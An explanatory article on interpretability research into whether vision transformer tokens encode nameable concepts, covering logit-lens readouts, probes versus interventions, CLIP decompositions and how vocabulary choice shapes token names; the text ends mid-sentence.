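# Do tokens in vision transformers represent concepts? Interpretation, editing and the evidence

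## Vision transformers, tokens and concepts

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It then updates the tokens many times before giving an answer such as "car". Some researchers hold that these tokens stand for concepts, meaning properties a person can name or recognise. One token might stand for a wheel, another for a stretch of road, and another for the lettering on a sign. If they are right, naming the tokens would explain in words how the network reached its answer and show where to intervene when the answer is wrong. Whether they are right depends on how the network builds the tokens and on what "stand for" means, since the phrase can mean several things.

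### From an image to a list of tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, until then used mostly for language, to images with as few changes as possible. Suppose we divide a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph of a car parked in a street into square patches. Patches 16 pixels on a side form a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Patches 32 pixels on a side form a 7 by 7 grid, or 49. In general, an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$.

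A 16-pixel patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. The same learned matrix turns each patch's numbers into a vector of length $D$, and the vector keeps that length throughout the network. The "Base" model has $D = 768$, 12 processing blocks and 86 million parameters. The "Large" model has $D = 1{,}024$, 24 blocks and 307 million parameters. Short model names usually combine model size and patch size, so ViT-B/32 is a Base model with 32-pixel patches.

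The list of patch vectors does not yet record where each patch came from, so the model adds a position embedding to each one, a learned vector that differs for each slot in the grid. Without these embeddings, shuffling the patches would not change the model's answer. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left them out of a ViT-B/16, its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from 64.2% to 61.4% in a test that fits a simple classifier on five labelled images per class. They call the gap large, though the model still classified most of the images correctly without position information.

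The model then adds one more vector, the class token, to the front of the list. This token belongs to no patch and starts out identical for every image, and it collects the information needed for the final answer. Some later models add further tokens without a patch, called registers. The photograph of the car is now 197 vectors, or 50 with the larger patches.

### Blocks, attention and the residual stream

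The list then passes through the blocks, which many papers simply call layers. Each block has two parts, an attention layer (MSA, for multi-head self-attention) and a small two-layer network (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). If $\mathbf{z}_{\ell}$ is the whole list of vectors after block $\ell$, the two updates are

$$\mathbf{z}'_{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$$

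$$\mathbf{z}_{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_{\ell})) + \mathbf{z}'_{\ell}$$

where LN, layer normalisation, rescales each vector on its own. The value of one token's vector at a given block is its hidden state there.

The attention layer computes three shorter vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with every token $j$'s key, scales the results, and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. Token $i$ then receives the sum of all the values in the image, each multiplied by its weight. A Base model runs 12 such operations, or heads, in parallel in every block and combines their results. The MLP instead applies the same weights to each token separately, so its output for the front wheel's token depends only on that token's current vector.

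Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between tokens. In *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) state the general principle that an "in-token" operation such as the MLP can rearrange what a token already contains, but only an "inter-token" operation can add new information. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, so after a single block the vector at the front wheel's position may contain information about the sky.

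Both equations end by adding the old value back in. For one token $i$, with $\mathbf{a}_{\ell}^i$ for what attention contributes in block $\ell$ and $\mathbf{m}_{\ell}^i$ for what the MLP contributes, unrolling them over all $L$ blocks gives

$$\mathbf{z}_L^i = \mathbf{z}_0^i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\mathbf{a}_{\ell}^i + \mathbf{m}_{\ell}^i\right)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it, for language models, as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. According to the paper, part of the stream at one token may be reserved for information about other tokens. The individual coordinates of the vector also have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space,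 adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a concept such as "wheel" to correspond to a single coordinate, which is partly why many researchers look for directions instead (the linear representation hypothesis).

After the last block, the standard model normalises the class token and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per class, which gives each class a score. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. The patch tokens from the last block don't affect this answer, because a patch token can influence it only through attention in a later block. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the patch tokens instead of using a class token, and found that this works about as well with a suitable learning rate. Ignoring the final patch tokens is therefore a feature of the standard design, not of all vision transformers.

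### Three kinds of model

Most of the evidence comes from three families of models that share this architecture but are trained differently. Supervised classifiers learn from images labeled from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. For a batch of $n$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $n$ true pairings and lowers that of the $n^2 - n$ false ones. To classify the photograph, CLIP encodes the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. In the vision transformer versions, the image's vector comes from the class token's final-layer output, so training matches each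 caption to the whole image and never to an individual patch token.

DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) learned from 142 million images without labels or captions. A student network learns to match a teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's own. One loss compares their class tokens on different crops of the same image. Another compares their patch tokens at positions hidden from the student but visible to the teacher. DINOv2 therefore trains its patch tokens directly, whereas CLIP and the usual classifier train them only through their effect on the class token. A finding about patch tokens in one family of models may well not hold in another.

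### Patches are not words

The title of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' paper likens patches to words. The comparison is exact for how the transformer processes them, but loose for what they mean. A language model has a fixed vocabulary (CLIP's text network has 49,152 entries, words and pieces of words) and a table with one learned vector for each entry. Patches have no such table. Each patch consists of 768 numbers that can each take 256 values, so there are too many possible patches to list, and hardly any two photographs share one.

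Vision transformers also differ from many language models in their inputs and outputs. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, point out that many language models use the same matrix to turn words into vectors at the input and vectors back into words at the output, which makes it natural to translate the hidden states in between into words too. A vision transformer takes in pixels and outputs classes or, in CLIP's case, a match with a caption, so there is no obvious dictionary at either end for translating its intermediate hidden states.

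Patch borders also depend on how the image is framed. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that a supervised model has a first-layer feature (a variable the model computes, whether or not a person can name it) that responds to L-shaped corners. The feature responds when the corner sits well inside a patch but not when a grid line runs through it. Shifting the photograph of the car eight pixels to the left changes the contents of every patch, even though the scene is the same. If a token comes to represent a whole wheel, attention must have combined information from the patches that contain its parts.

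### What "this token represents a car" can mean

When a researcher says that the hidden state of a patch token at some layer represents a car, the claim could be that information about the car can be decoded from it. To test this, one trains a small classifier (a probe, usually a linear one) on hidden states from many images with and without cars, then checks whether it can tell the two apart on new images. The word "car" comes from the researcher, who supplies the labels.

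A second meaning is that the vector lies where the model puts cars. A supervised classifier has a row of its output matrix for each class, and CLIP has the text vector of "a car". If the token's vector scores higher against that than against the alternatives, it sits in the model's own place for cars, and no extra training went into finding out. Vilas and colleagues ran this test on every patch token in several classifiers. In ViT-B/32, 60.73% of the patch tokens in the last block scored the image's correct class highest out of 1,000, although the training only ever applied that matrix to the class token. When they cut attention between patch tokens, the share fell to 0.12%, about what guessing would give. So the class content was real and the tokens had got it from one another. (Where a model "puts" a concept is less clear in the middle of the network, where there is no output matrix to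 consult, and much of the disagreement over tokens starts there.)

The third meaning is that the model uses the token as a car in later computation. If the token had encoded a bicycle instead, that computation would have changed to match. Testing this requires an intervention, which changes a hidden state or component during a run to see how the output is affected. One form, ablation, removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its average. Another, activation patching, copies a hidden state from a run on one image into a run on another.

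The 60.73% result satisfies the second meaning but cannot satisfy the third. It describes the patch tokens' hidden states after the last block, which a model that answers from the class token does not use. Vilas and colleagues note that the last patch information available to the class token comes from the block before. The same tokens may have affected the answer in earlier blocks, but a map of the final patch tokens, each labelled with its correct class, shows states the answer did not depend on.

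### A model that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compare what can be decoded from a network's tokens with what the network uses. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count one to ten objects in artificial images, and it reached 100% accuracy. The objects were black squares one patch in size and rectangles three patches long, all aligned to the patch grid. Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token, and separately copied the activations of the same kinds of token from one run into another.

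In the basic pair of images, the model answers 2 for the one with objects A and B, and 1 for the one with only A. Copying B's token from the first run into the empty place in the second changes the answer to 2, but only in the early layers, while the model is still processing local content. More surprisingly, copying A's token in the middle layers from the two-object run over A's token in the one-object run also changes the answer from 1 to 2. A itself is the same in both images, but by then its token contains some information about how many objects there are elsewhere.

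Yet the probes could recover little of the count from those middle-layer tokens. In the final layers they recovered it from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens there had no effect. Similarly, a probe could recover the count from the class token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers attention is still collecting partial information from the object tokens and writing it to the class token, so anything patched into the class token gets updated again. Near the end, on this account, the class token has settled, and attention no longer passes on the accurate count held in the object tokens.

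Copying tokens could not have had an effect at the very last layer, for the reason just given about the 60.73%. But the effect had already disappeared a little earlier, which is more informative because attention could still have drawn on the tokens there. In an example with four objects, copying one object's token changed the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0) and had no effect from layer 9 on. It never restored the full count of four, so the middle-layer tokens seem to push the answer towards a higher number rather than encode the number itself. The experiment used one trained network and toy images, with 20 image pairs for the patching. This is enough to show that information can be decodable from a vision transformer's tokens without the network using it, but not how often this happens in CLIP on ordinary photographs.

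### What probes and interventions can establish

A later paper, *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (2026), calls the gap a recurring finding, though the study it cites for vision transformers is Huang and Chang's, and its other cases come mostly from models that process text. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) looked at how a language model infers its user's expertise. A probe finds the attribute most easily at layer 8, but intervening on it there has no effect, and interventions start to work only near layer 36. This is roughly what one should expect from a residual stream, where information stays available to a probe long before and long after the model uses it, unless something removes it.

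A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can extract, but shows little about where or whether the model uses it. A very capable probe can show even less. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full 4,096-number hidden state of Chameleon-7B, a model for both images and text, could distinguish tasks at every depth, so it gave no hint of where the relevant computation took place. When a linear probe does badly, the information may still be present in a less accessible form, as *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) argues. In two of the vision-language models it examines, object and colour information that was hard to decode from the image network became easy to decode again further downstream. Decoding also does not show which tokens matter. Vilas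 and colleagues trained probes for each token position and layer of ViT-B/32, then deleted tokens in the order of their probe scores. They found that the scores did not significantly predict how much the model's decision depended on a token.

Interventions test directly whether a model uses information, but they also leave gaps. When patching a token changes the answer, the token matters on those images, but the change does not show what the token carried. A's token, for example, altered the count without holding it. When patching changes nothing, the model may still use the information through another token or route. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives a clear example in two-layer text models that learned to close nested brackets. A probe could estimate the nesting depth from the residual stream (a correlation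 of 0.67), but removing the directions it relied on did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the model. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection. Interventions on the queries and keys then showed that the depth directions help determine where attention goes, a role the first ablation had missed.

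Evidence that a token represents a car in the third sense should include an intervention that changes the car content and little else, a resulting change in the output that is specific to cars, and a comparison with random changes of the same size. Few claims about token concepts have all three.

Researchers who look for concepts in vision transformers start from one or more of three working assumptions about where to find them. Concepts may lie in single tokens (each with its own name), in directions that all tokens share, or in regions of the representation space and relations between tokens. The next three sections explain these assumptions. The evidence bears on four questions: whether a token's content belongs to its place in the image, whether token concepts explain how the model reaches its answer, whether editing them changes the answer as predicted, and whether the concepts found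 are real features of the model or products of the method.

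## The view that each token holds a nameable concept

According to the first of the three views, each of the 50 tokens that ViT-B/32 makes from the photograph of the car has, at any given layer, a meaning that a word or short phrase can express. One token would mean "wheel", another "road", and the token for the patch over the number plate "text". A table with one name per token per layer would then describe a run of the model, and a person could follow the model's progress by reading it.

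The architecture gives some reason to expect each token to hold a nameable concept. Training ties the final class token to names, and patch tokens pass through the same value maps and MLPs in every block. If those weights push the class token towards "car" when it contains information about wheels and headlights, they may well push a patch token with similar contents the same way. Three methods published in 2023 rely on this reasoning without training anything new. They differ in how they connect a hidden state in the middle of the network to the names at the end.

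### Scoring a patch token as if it were the class token

The shortest route skips the remaining blocks. Vilas and colleagues apply the classifier's output matrix $E$ to hidden states from every block, not only the last, and record where the image's correct class lands in the ranking:

$$\mathbf{p}_{\ell}^i = E\,\mathbf{z}_{\ell}^i, \qquad r_{\ell}^i = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of classes and $k$ is the number that score above the correct one. The score $r$ is 1 when the correct class ranks first and 0.999 when it ranks second among 1,000 classes. A token counts as identifiable only if $r = 1$. Researchers who study language models call this kind of readout the logit lens.

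The rate of 60.73% for the last block of ViT-B/32 turns out to be towards the low end. It was 67.04% for ViT-B/16, 72.58% for ViT-L/16, and 90.35% for a model fine-tuned on a set with only 100 classes. The lowest rate, 52.09%, came from a model that averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token. This is odd at first sight, since that model does train its final patch tokens, but a likely reason is that only the average has to point to the class. In every variant, the share of images with at least one identifiable token exceeded the model's accuracy, so some images that the model got wrong still had a patch token that ranked the right class first. (With 49 or more tokens per image there are many chances for this to happen, although networks with random weights did significantly worse.)

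The mean of $r$ rises over the blocks in all seven variants, for both the patch tokens and the class token, and $r$ varies more among the patch tokens. The patch tokens need attention between patches to represent the class, since cutting that attention nearly erased the class from them. When Vilas and colleagues instead cut the attention between the patch tokens and the class token, the patch tokens' rate did not change, so they aren't copying the class from the class token.

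Part of what patches get from one another is context. The images come from ImageNet-S, a set that marks which pixels belong to the labelled object. In the last block of ViT-B/32, 71.91% of the tokens on the object were identifiable, meaning that they ranked the object's class first out of 1,000, against 56.24% of those on the background. The object's tokens also became identifiable earlier. Deleting the background tokens from the input lowered the object's rate to 44.70%. Deleting the object's tokens lowered the background's rate less, to 38.68%. Vilas and colleagues infer that the class embeddings have absorbed the usual surroundings of each class. This is a mixed result for the view that tokens hold nameable concepts. The tokens clearly have nameable content, but a grass token that ranks "zebra" first may represent only the kind of place where zebras are found.

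Colouring each patch by its highest-scoring class produces a map of the picture. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, note that in an ImageNet classifier the tokens over an object tend to align with that object's class embedding in the late layers, although the training does not require this. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat's patches read as "cat" and the toilet's patches as "toilet", so the map resembles a rough segmentation. The cat's patches read as "dog" one block before they read as "cat". Some patches are misread, such as the centre of a green apple, which reads as "bagel".

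These maps are vivid, but they come from only a few example pictures. The 56.24% figure for background tokens suggests that in a typical ImageNet photograph, with one labelled object, tokens well outside the object's outline often yield its name too.

### Sending a token to the end alone

Applying the output matrix to a hidden state from the middle of the network assumes that the state is already in the format of the final layer. Chen and colleagues avoid this assumption for CLIP by letting the remaining blocks do the conversion. The difficulty is that a normal run would mix in content from other tokens on the way. So they switch attention off from the chosen layer onwards and keep only the in-token operations:

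$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}}'_{k} = f_V(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_{k-1})) + \tilde{\mathbf{z}}_{k-1}$$

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_{k} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde{\mathbf{z}}'_{k})) + \tilde{\mathbf{z}}'_{k}$$

The function $f_V$ is the linear map that computes a token's value in the attention layer. At the end, the token gets the name of the closest text in a chosen vocabulary $V$:

$$\text{name} = \arg\max_{t \in V}\; \cos\!\left(P\,\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_L,\; T(t)\right)$$

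where $T(t)$ is CLIP's vector for the text $t$ and $P$ is the projection that CLIP normally applies to the final class token.

"Switching attention off" is a slightly misleading description, because the value map stays. What the method does is let the token attend only to itself. To see this, write out what attention adds to token $i$ in a normal run. With $A_{ij}^h$ for the attention weights in head $h$, and $W_{VO}^h$ for that head's value map followed by its part of the matrix that combines the heads, it is

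$$\mathbf{a}^i = \sum_h \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, W_{VO}^h\, \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}^j)$$

Now hide every other token from token $i$. The softmax has one candidate left, and a softmax over one candidate returns 1 whatever the query and key are. So $A_{ii}^h = 1$, all other weights are 0, and the double sum shrinks to

$$\mathbf{a}^i = \sum_h W_{VO}^h\, \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}^i) = f_V(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}^i))$$

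which is the attention term in the modified block, if $f_V$ includes the combining matrix. Queries and keys drop out, which is why Chen and colleagues don't need to compute them.

The names can be quite descriptive, such as "orange vehicle", "wheels and tires" and "a group of cars" in one photograph of vehicles. Chen and colleagues take sequences of these names as evidence of how CLIP reasons from parts to wholes, and also use the names to choose which tokens to replace.

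### Dividing CLIP's output among its tokens

A third method starts at the output and works backwards. Because of the residual stream, CLIP's image vector is a sum of what the layers wrote to the class token. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split that sum by layer, by attention head and by token. Leaving layer normalisation aside (the paper's appendix works it in), what attention in block $\ell$ contributes to the output is

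$$P\,\mathbf{a}_{\ell}^{\mathrm{cls}} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \mathbf{c}_{i,\ell,h}, \qquad \mathbf{c}_{i,\ell,h} = \alpha_i^{\ell,h}\; P\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}^i$$

where $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ is the weight that the class token gives token $i$, and $i = 0$ is the class token itself. Each $\mathbf{c}_{i,\ell,h}$ lies in the space that CLIP shares with text. Summing over layers and heads gives one vector $\mathbf{c}_i$ per patch, and the dot product $\langle \mathbf{c}_i, T(t)\rangle$ measures how much that patch contributed towards the text $t$.

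Because dot products are linear, the image's score for "a car", before CLIP divides by the vectors' lengths, is the sum of the patches' scores plus contributions from the MLPs and the class token. These extra contributions are small. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14 and from 70.22% to 67.04% in ViT-B/16. Doing the same for the attention layers before the last four also made little difference.

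The patch scores form a heatmap, which a threshold turns into a segmentation. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, this method correctly classified 75.21% of pixels as object or background. The best of six earlier heatmap methods reached 70.27%, and the class token's raw attention weights reached 65.67%. CLIP was not trained on outlines, so this is good evidence that the information the class token takes from a patch often concerns the object there.

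The three readouts treat a patch token entering the last block differently. Vilas and colleagues' method applies the output matrix to it directly. Chen and colleagues' method first adds the output of every head's value map, each at full weight, and then the output of the MLP. Gandelsman and colleagues' method uses the same value maps but multiplies each by the weight that the class token gave this patch in the actual run, and leaves out the original vector. So a patch that the class token ignores gets a name from Chen and colleagues' method but a contribution near zero from Gandelsman and colleagues' method.

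The third method therefore gives stronger evidence of what the model uses, because it describes a computation that took place. However, it covers only direct effects, as Gandelsman and colleagues point out. If information moves from the wheel's token to a neighbouring token in block 8, and from that neighbour to the class token in block 22, the heatmap attributes the contribution to the neighbour. The formula also depends on the plain architecture. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that it does not apply directly to vision transformers with other forms of attention, such as attention within windows.

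### How well the names match the image

Chen and colleagues tested the names they had given to tokens in CLIP ViT-B/32 on the 3,297 validation images of VAW, a dataset of photographs with boxes around objects and labels for their attributes. In the first test, they selected tokens whose top-ranked text was an object or attribute that annotators had marked in that image. They masked all instances of the object, ran the model again, and measured how far the original name dropped in the token's ranking. As a comparison, they masked the same total area at random. Masking the named object shifted the ranking 40% to 120% more than random masking did.

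The second test asked where each token gets its information. Attention rollout, a method that combines the attention weights of successive layers, estimates which parts of the image feed into a token. Chen and colleagues kept the strongest part of this map (values above 0.9 after rescaling) and calculated how much of it lay inside the boxes of the named object:

$$\mathrm{IOP} = \frac{\text{area}(\text{box} \cap \text{map})}{\text{area}(\text{map})}$$

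IOP divides the overlap by the area of the map alone, because a token that draws on one door of a car can still correctly be called "car". A much larger share of tokens than of random masks had an IOP above 0.75.

Both results support the names, since a readout that returned arbitrary words would fail both tests. But the tests include only tokens whose name matches something in the annotations, so they don't show how many tokens got a wrong or meaningless name. The random baselines are also fairly easy to beat. In the first test, covering the car removes its influence from every token that attention has carried it to, so a road token named "car" would also pass. In the second, attention probably favours prominent objects whatever the token's name, while random masks do not. Giving each token the name of another object in the same picture would have been a stricter comparison.

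### Visual tokens inside language models

A second body of evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. In a common design, an image encoder such as CLIP produces patch tokens, a small adapter network converts them into "visual tokens", and a language model processes these alongside the words of the question. The logit lens is more natural here than in a classifier, because the language model's output matrix has a row for every entry in its vocabulary.

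Neo and colleagues applied it to LLaVA 1.5, which uses CLIP ViT-L/14 and produces 576 visual tokens per image. In 170 photographs with a fairly large object, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to the correct object word at the best layer, which was on average layer 25.7 of 33. They picked the best layer separately for each image, so this figure overstates the result somewhat. A smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, reached 6.5%. Some of the other tokens decoded to words more specific than the object's name. On a patterned sweater, for example, the readout gave "diam" (presumably the start of "diamond") and "cross".

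They also tested whether the object's tokens matter for identifying it, this time with 4,318 images of small objects. They replaced chosen visual tokens with an average token before these entered the language model, then counted how often LLaVA failed to identify an object it had initially identified correctly.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Lost when describing the image | Lost when answering a question |
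|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 12.6 | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.79% | 86.67% |
| Chosen by a gradient method | 40 | 48.72% | 50.00% |
| Random | 40 | 2.44% | 0.00% |

The questions came from a separate, hand-picked set of 100 images. The information that LLaVA needs to identify an object is evidently concentrated in and around the object's tokens. Blocking attention from those tokens to the position where the answer begins had the largest effect in the middle-to-late layers, where the names also become readable. Like the patching experiments on the counting model, these experiments do not show what information the tokens carried, or whether the information that matters is what can be read as words with the logit lens.

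A token may not hold the concept it decodes to. In one example from Neo and colleagues, a picture of apples, background tokens decoded to number words, as if they held the count. Replacing those tokens did not change LLaVA's description of the image, and the number words still appeared in the readout. Neo and colleagues suspect that the language model produces these words itself.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used vocabulary rankings to study mistakes, such as answering "green" about a red traffic light. For each visual token on the object, they calculated the share of competing words (the other colours, in this example) that ranked below the right one, and trained a small classifier on these scores across all layers. On more than 6,000 VAW images, the classifier detected whether the object and attribute were both present with an area under the ROC curve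 of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It indicated that evidence for the right answer was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. After allowing for the classifier's own mistakes, the lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%, given an assumption about how the classifier behaves when the evidence is made clearer or fainter.

If this is right, "red" can often be read from the tokens on a traffic light even when the model outputs "green". That supports the claim that tokens have nameable content, but undermines using the names to explain the model's answer. The evidence in the tokens can still be of some use to the model. When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object's region, they corrected errors of this kind twice as often as errors where the classifier had found no evidence.

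### Whether a token keeps its meaning on the way

Chen and colleagues' method depends on the hypothesis that a token which stops attending to others keeps the same semantic information in all later layers. They rely on the principle that in-token operations add no new information, which is correct as a claim about information.

But a token's name comes from the text nearest its vector, and a vector can move without losing information. A block that swapped the positions of "cat" and "dog" vectors would lose no information. A probe trained on its output would distinguish cats from dogs perfectly, but the nearest text would be wrong every time.

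Less extreme changes are quite likely, because MLPs alter a token's content as well as passing it along. In the classifiers that Vilas and colleagues studied, the MLPs near the end of the network contain output vectors that closely resemble particular class embeddings, and add them to a token when the right pattern appears in it. A token with a strip of asphalt and a white line might thus move towards the "highway" embedding because of an association in the weights, even if the patch shows a car park. In most earlier blocks, the MLPs raised the correct class's score in fewer tokens than expected by chance. These results are from supervised models, so CLIP may behave differently, but they are evidence against assuming that MLPs leave a token's meaning unchanged.

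The model also never took this path in training. If a token in ViT-B/32 spreads its attention evenly over all 50 tokens, its own value enters the sum with a weight of 0.02. In the readout, that weight is 1 in every head of every remaining block, so the later layers may receive vectors of a kind they have never processed before.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and measured the shift by comparing the average token after a block with attention and after the same block without it. The distance between the two averages was 0.087 for patch tokens on VAW and 0.115 on satellite images of forests. The distances for the class token were smaller, at 0.079 and 0.090. In two-dimensional plots, the two sets of tokens mostly occupied the same regions, with the largest gap at the penultimate layer. They argue that the few operations left after that layer are close to linear, so the names may still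 be reasonable. This argument is strongest for late layers. They measured one block at a time, but a readout from layer 3 removes attention from all the blocks that follow, and the shifts could add up.

Their remedy is "random smoothing". At each layer they add random noise to the token, with a spread equal to the average shift measured there, pass 100 noisy copies through the layer, and average the results. If $g$ is what the layer does to a token, the readout uses

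$$\bar{g}(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{s=1}^{100} g(\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_s)$$

Averaging makes a small displacement of the token less likely to change its name. Averaging helped or made no difference in most of their token-editing experiments. But it cannot correct a consistent error. If a layer moves lone tokens towards "highway", it will move most of the 100 copies that way too.

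### How the vocabulary decides the name

Nearest-text retrieval always returns some text, and the choice is limited to the list that the researcher supplies. An example with three numbers shows how much depends on that list. Suppose a token arrives at the end as $(2, 2, 1)$, a vector of length 3, and the text vectors, all of length 1, are

- car: $(1, 0, 0)$
- sky: $(0, 0, 1)$
- road: $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$
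- wheel: $(0.6, 0.64, 0.48)$

The cosine similarity with "road" is $(2 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0)/3 = 0.93$, and the other similarities are calculated the same way.

| Words in the vocabulary | Similarity of each | Name of the token |
|---|---|---|
| car, sky | 0.67, 0.33 | car |
| car, sky, road | 0.67, 0.33, 0.93 | road |
| car, sky, road, wheel | 0.67, 0.33, 0.93, 0.99 | wheel |

The token is the same in all three rows, but a researcher using the first list would call it a car token, and one using the second would call it a road token. A different token, $(1, 0, -7)$, resembles none of the four words. Its similarities are 0.14 with "car", 0.08 with "road", −0.39 with "wheel" and −0.99 with "sky", so it also gets the name "car". Unless the researcher reports the similarity or sets a minimum for it, readers can't distinguish this label from a good match.

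Researchers make choices of this kind when they compile real lists. Chen and colleagues named the tokens of satellite images with 2,088 nouns and adjectives from captions of satellite images. For some everyday photographs, they used words from a collection of image-region descriptions. This is sensible, but a satellite token could only get a word that someone had used about a satellite image. To find car tokens for their editing experiment, they accepted any of 23 words, including "bike" and "caravan". A supervised classifier also has a fixed list, with gaps that the researcher did not choose. In one patch map from an ImageNet model, children playing were labelled "abaya", a loose robe.

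Enlarging the vocabulary makes bad names rarer. In the example, the name improves as the vocabulary grows. Chen and colleagues varied the vocabulary's size in one of their editing tasks, which required separating tokens about hair from all others, and found that larger vocabularies generally worked better. The benefit was greatest when the vocabulary and the list of hair words grew in proportion. When the two were out of balance, the procedure removed too many tokens or too few. Which tokens count as "hair" therefore still depends on the other words in the vocabulary.

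Gandelsman and colleagues also tested whether words do better than arbitrary vectors, though they described attention heads rather than tokens. From a pool of 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT, they selected 60 for each of the late heads in ViT-L/14 and kept only the part of the head's output that those sentences could express. The model still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% originally. At every list size they tried, the sentences did better than both single common words and random vectors, so the descriptions do capture something about the heads. Some heads had a clear theme, such as colours, shapes or counting. But the researchers had asked ChatGPT for extra sentences about patterns they noticed, including colours, which makes it easier for a head to be labelled "colours". Not every head had a single theme, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention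 Decomposition* (2025) gives one reason: there are far fewer heads than concepts, so each head has to encode several.

The largest demonstration of what the candidates contribute comes from Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*. They observe that existing lenses for language models follow one recipe. Take a set of descriptions $d_j$, each with a vector $\mathbf{r}_j$, compute a similarity to the hidden state,

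$$s_j = f(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{r}_j)$$

and return the descriptions with the highest scores. In the logit lens the vectors are the rows of the output matrix, and in the "embedding lens" they are those of the input matrix. (Chen and colleagues' readout fits the recipe too, with the attention-free path as part of $f$.) Both lenses for language models compare every layer to the same fixed vectors, and both can return only single entries of the vocabulary, which are often fragments of words.

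LatentLens instead compares visual tokens with the language model's hidden states for words in text. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million captions through the model and stored the vector of each word in its context at eight layers. A visual token over a tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". They had GPT-5 judge whether the five closest words described the marked patch or its surroundings. An average of 68% of visual tokens passed across 15 vision-language models and all layers, compared with 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. GPT-5 agreed substantially with human annotators on 1,020 cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

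So the low rates from earlier lenses were partly due to the lenses themselves. This supports the view, and the result also holds for models built on DINOv2, which was trained without text. However, the standard is lenient, since a token passes if just one of five words is suitable, and that word may refer to something directly visible, an abstract association, or something elsewhere in the image. A pass means that the token has some relation to a word a person would accept, which is much weaker than holding one concept with one name. Language-model layers have also processed these tokens, and the adapter was trained to make the language model produce captions, so the 68% rate does not carry over to the hidden states inside CLIP or DINOv2.

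### Pictures instead of words

*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) avoids the vocabulary problem by turning internal states of CLIP into images, which requires no vocabulary. It uses Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator whose diffusion decoder can draw a picture from a CLIP image vector. An earlier method, the Diffusion Lens, feeds an intermediate state straight to such a decoder. Pictures made this way from the residual stream began to resemble the input at about block 30 of 48, but those made from single attention heads mostly looked alike and were unrelated to the input.

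Their own method, the Diffusion Steering Lens, amplifies the contribution of one component. They run the model on the real image and on random noise, which gives two versions of a head's output, $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}^*$. They then replace the noise version with

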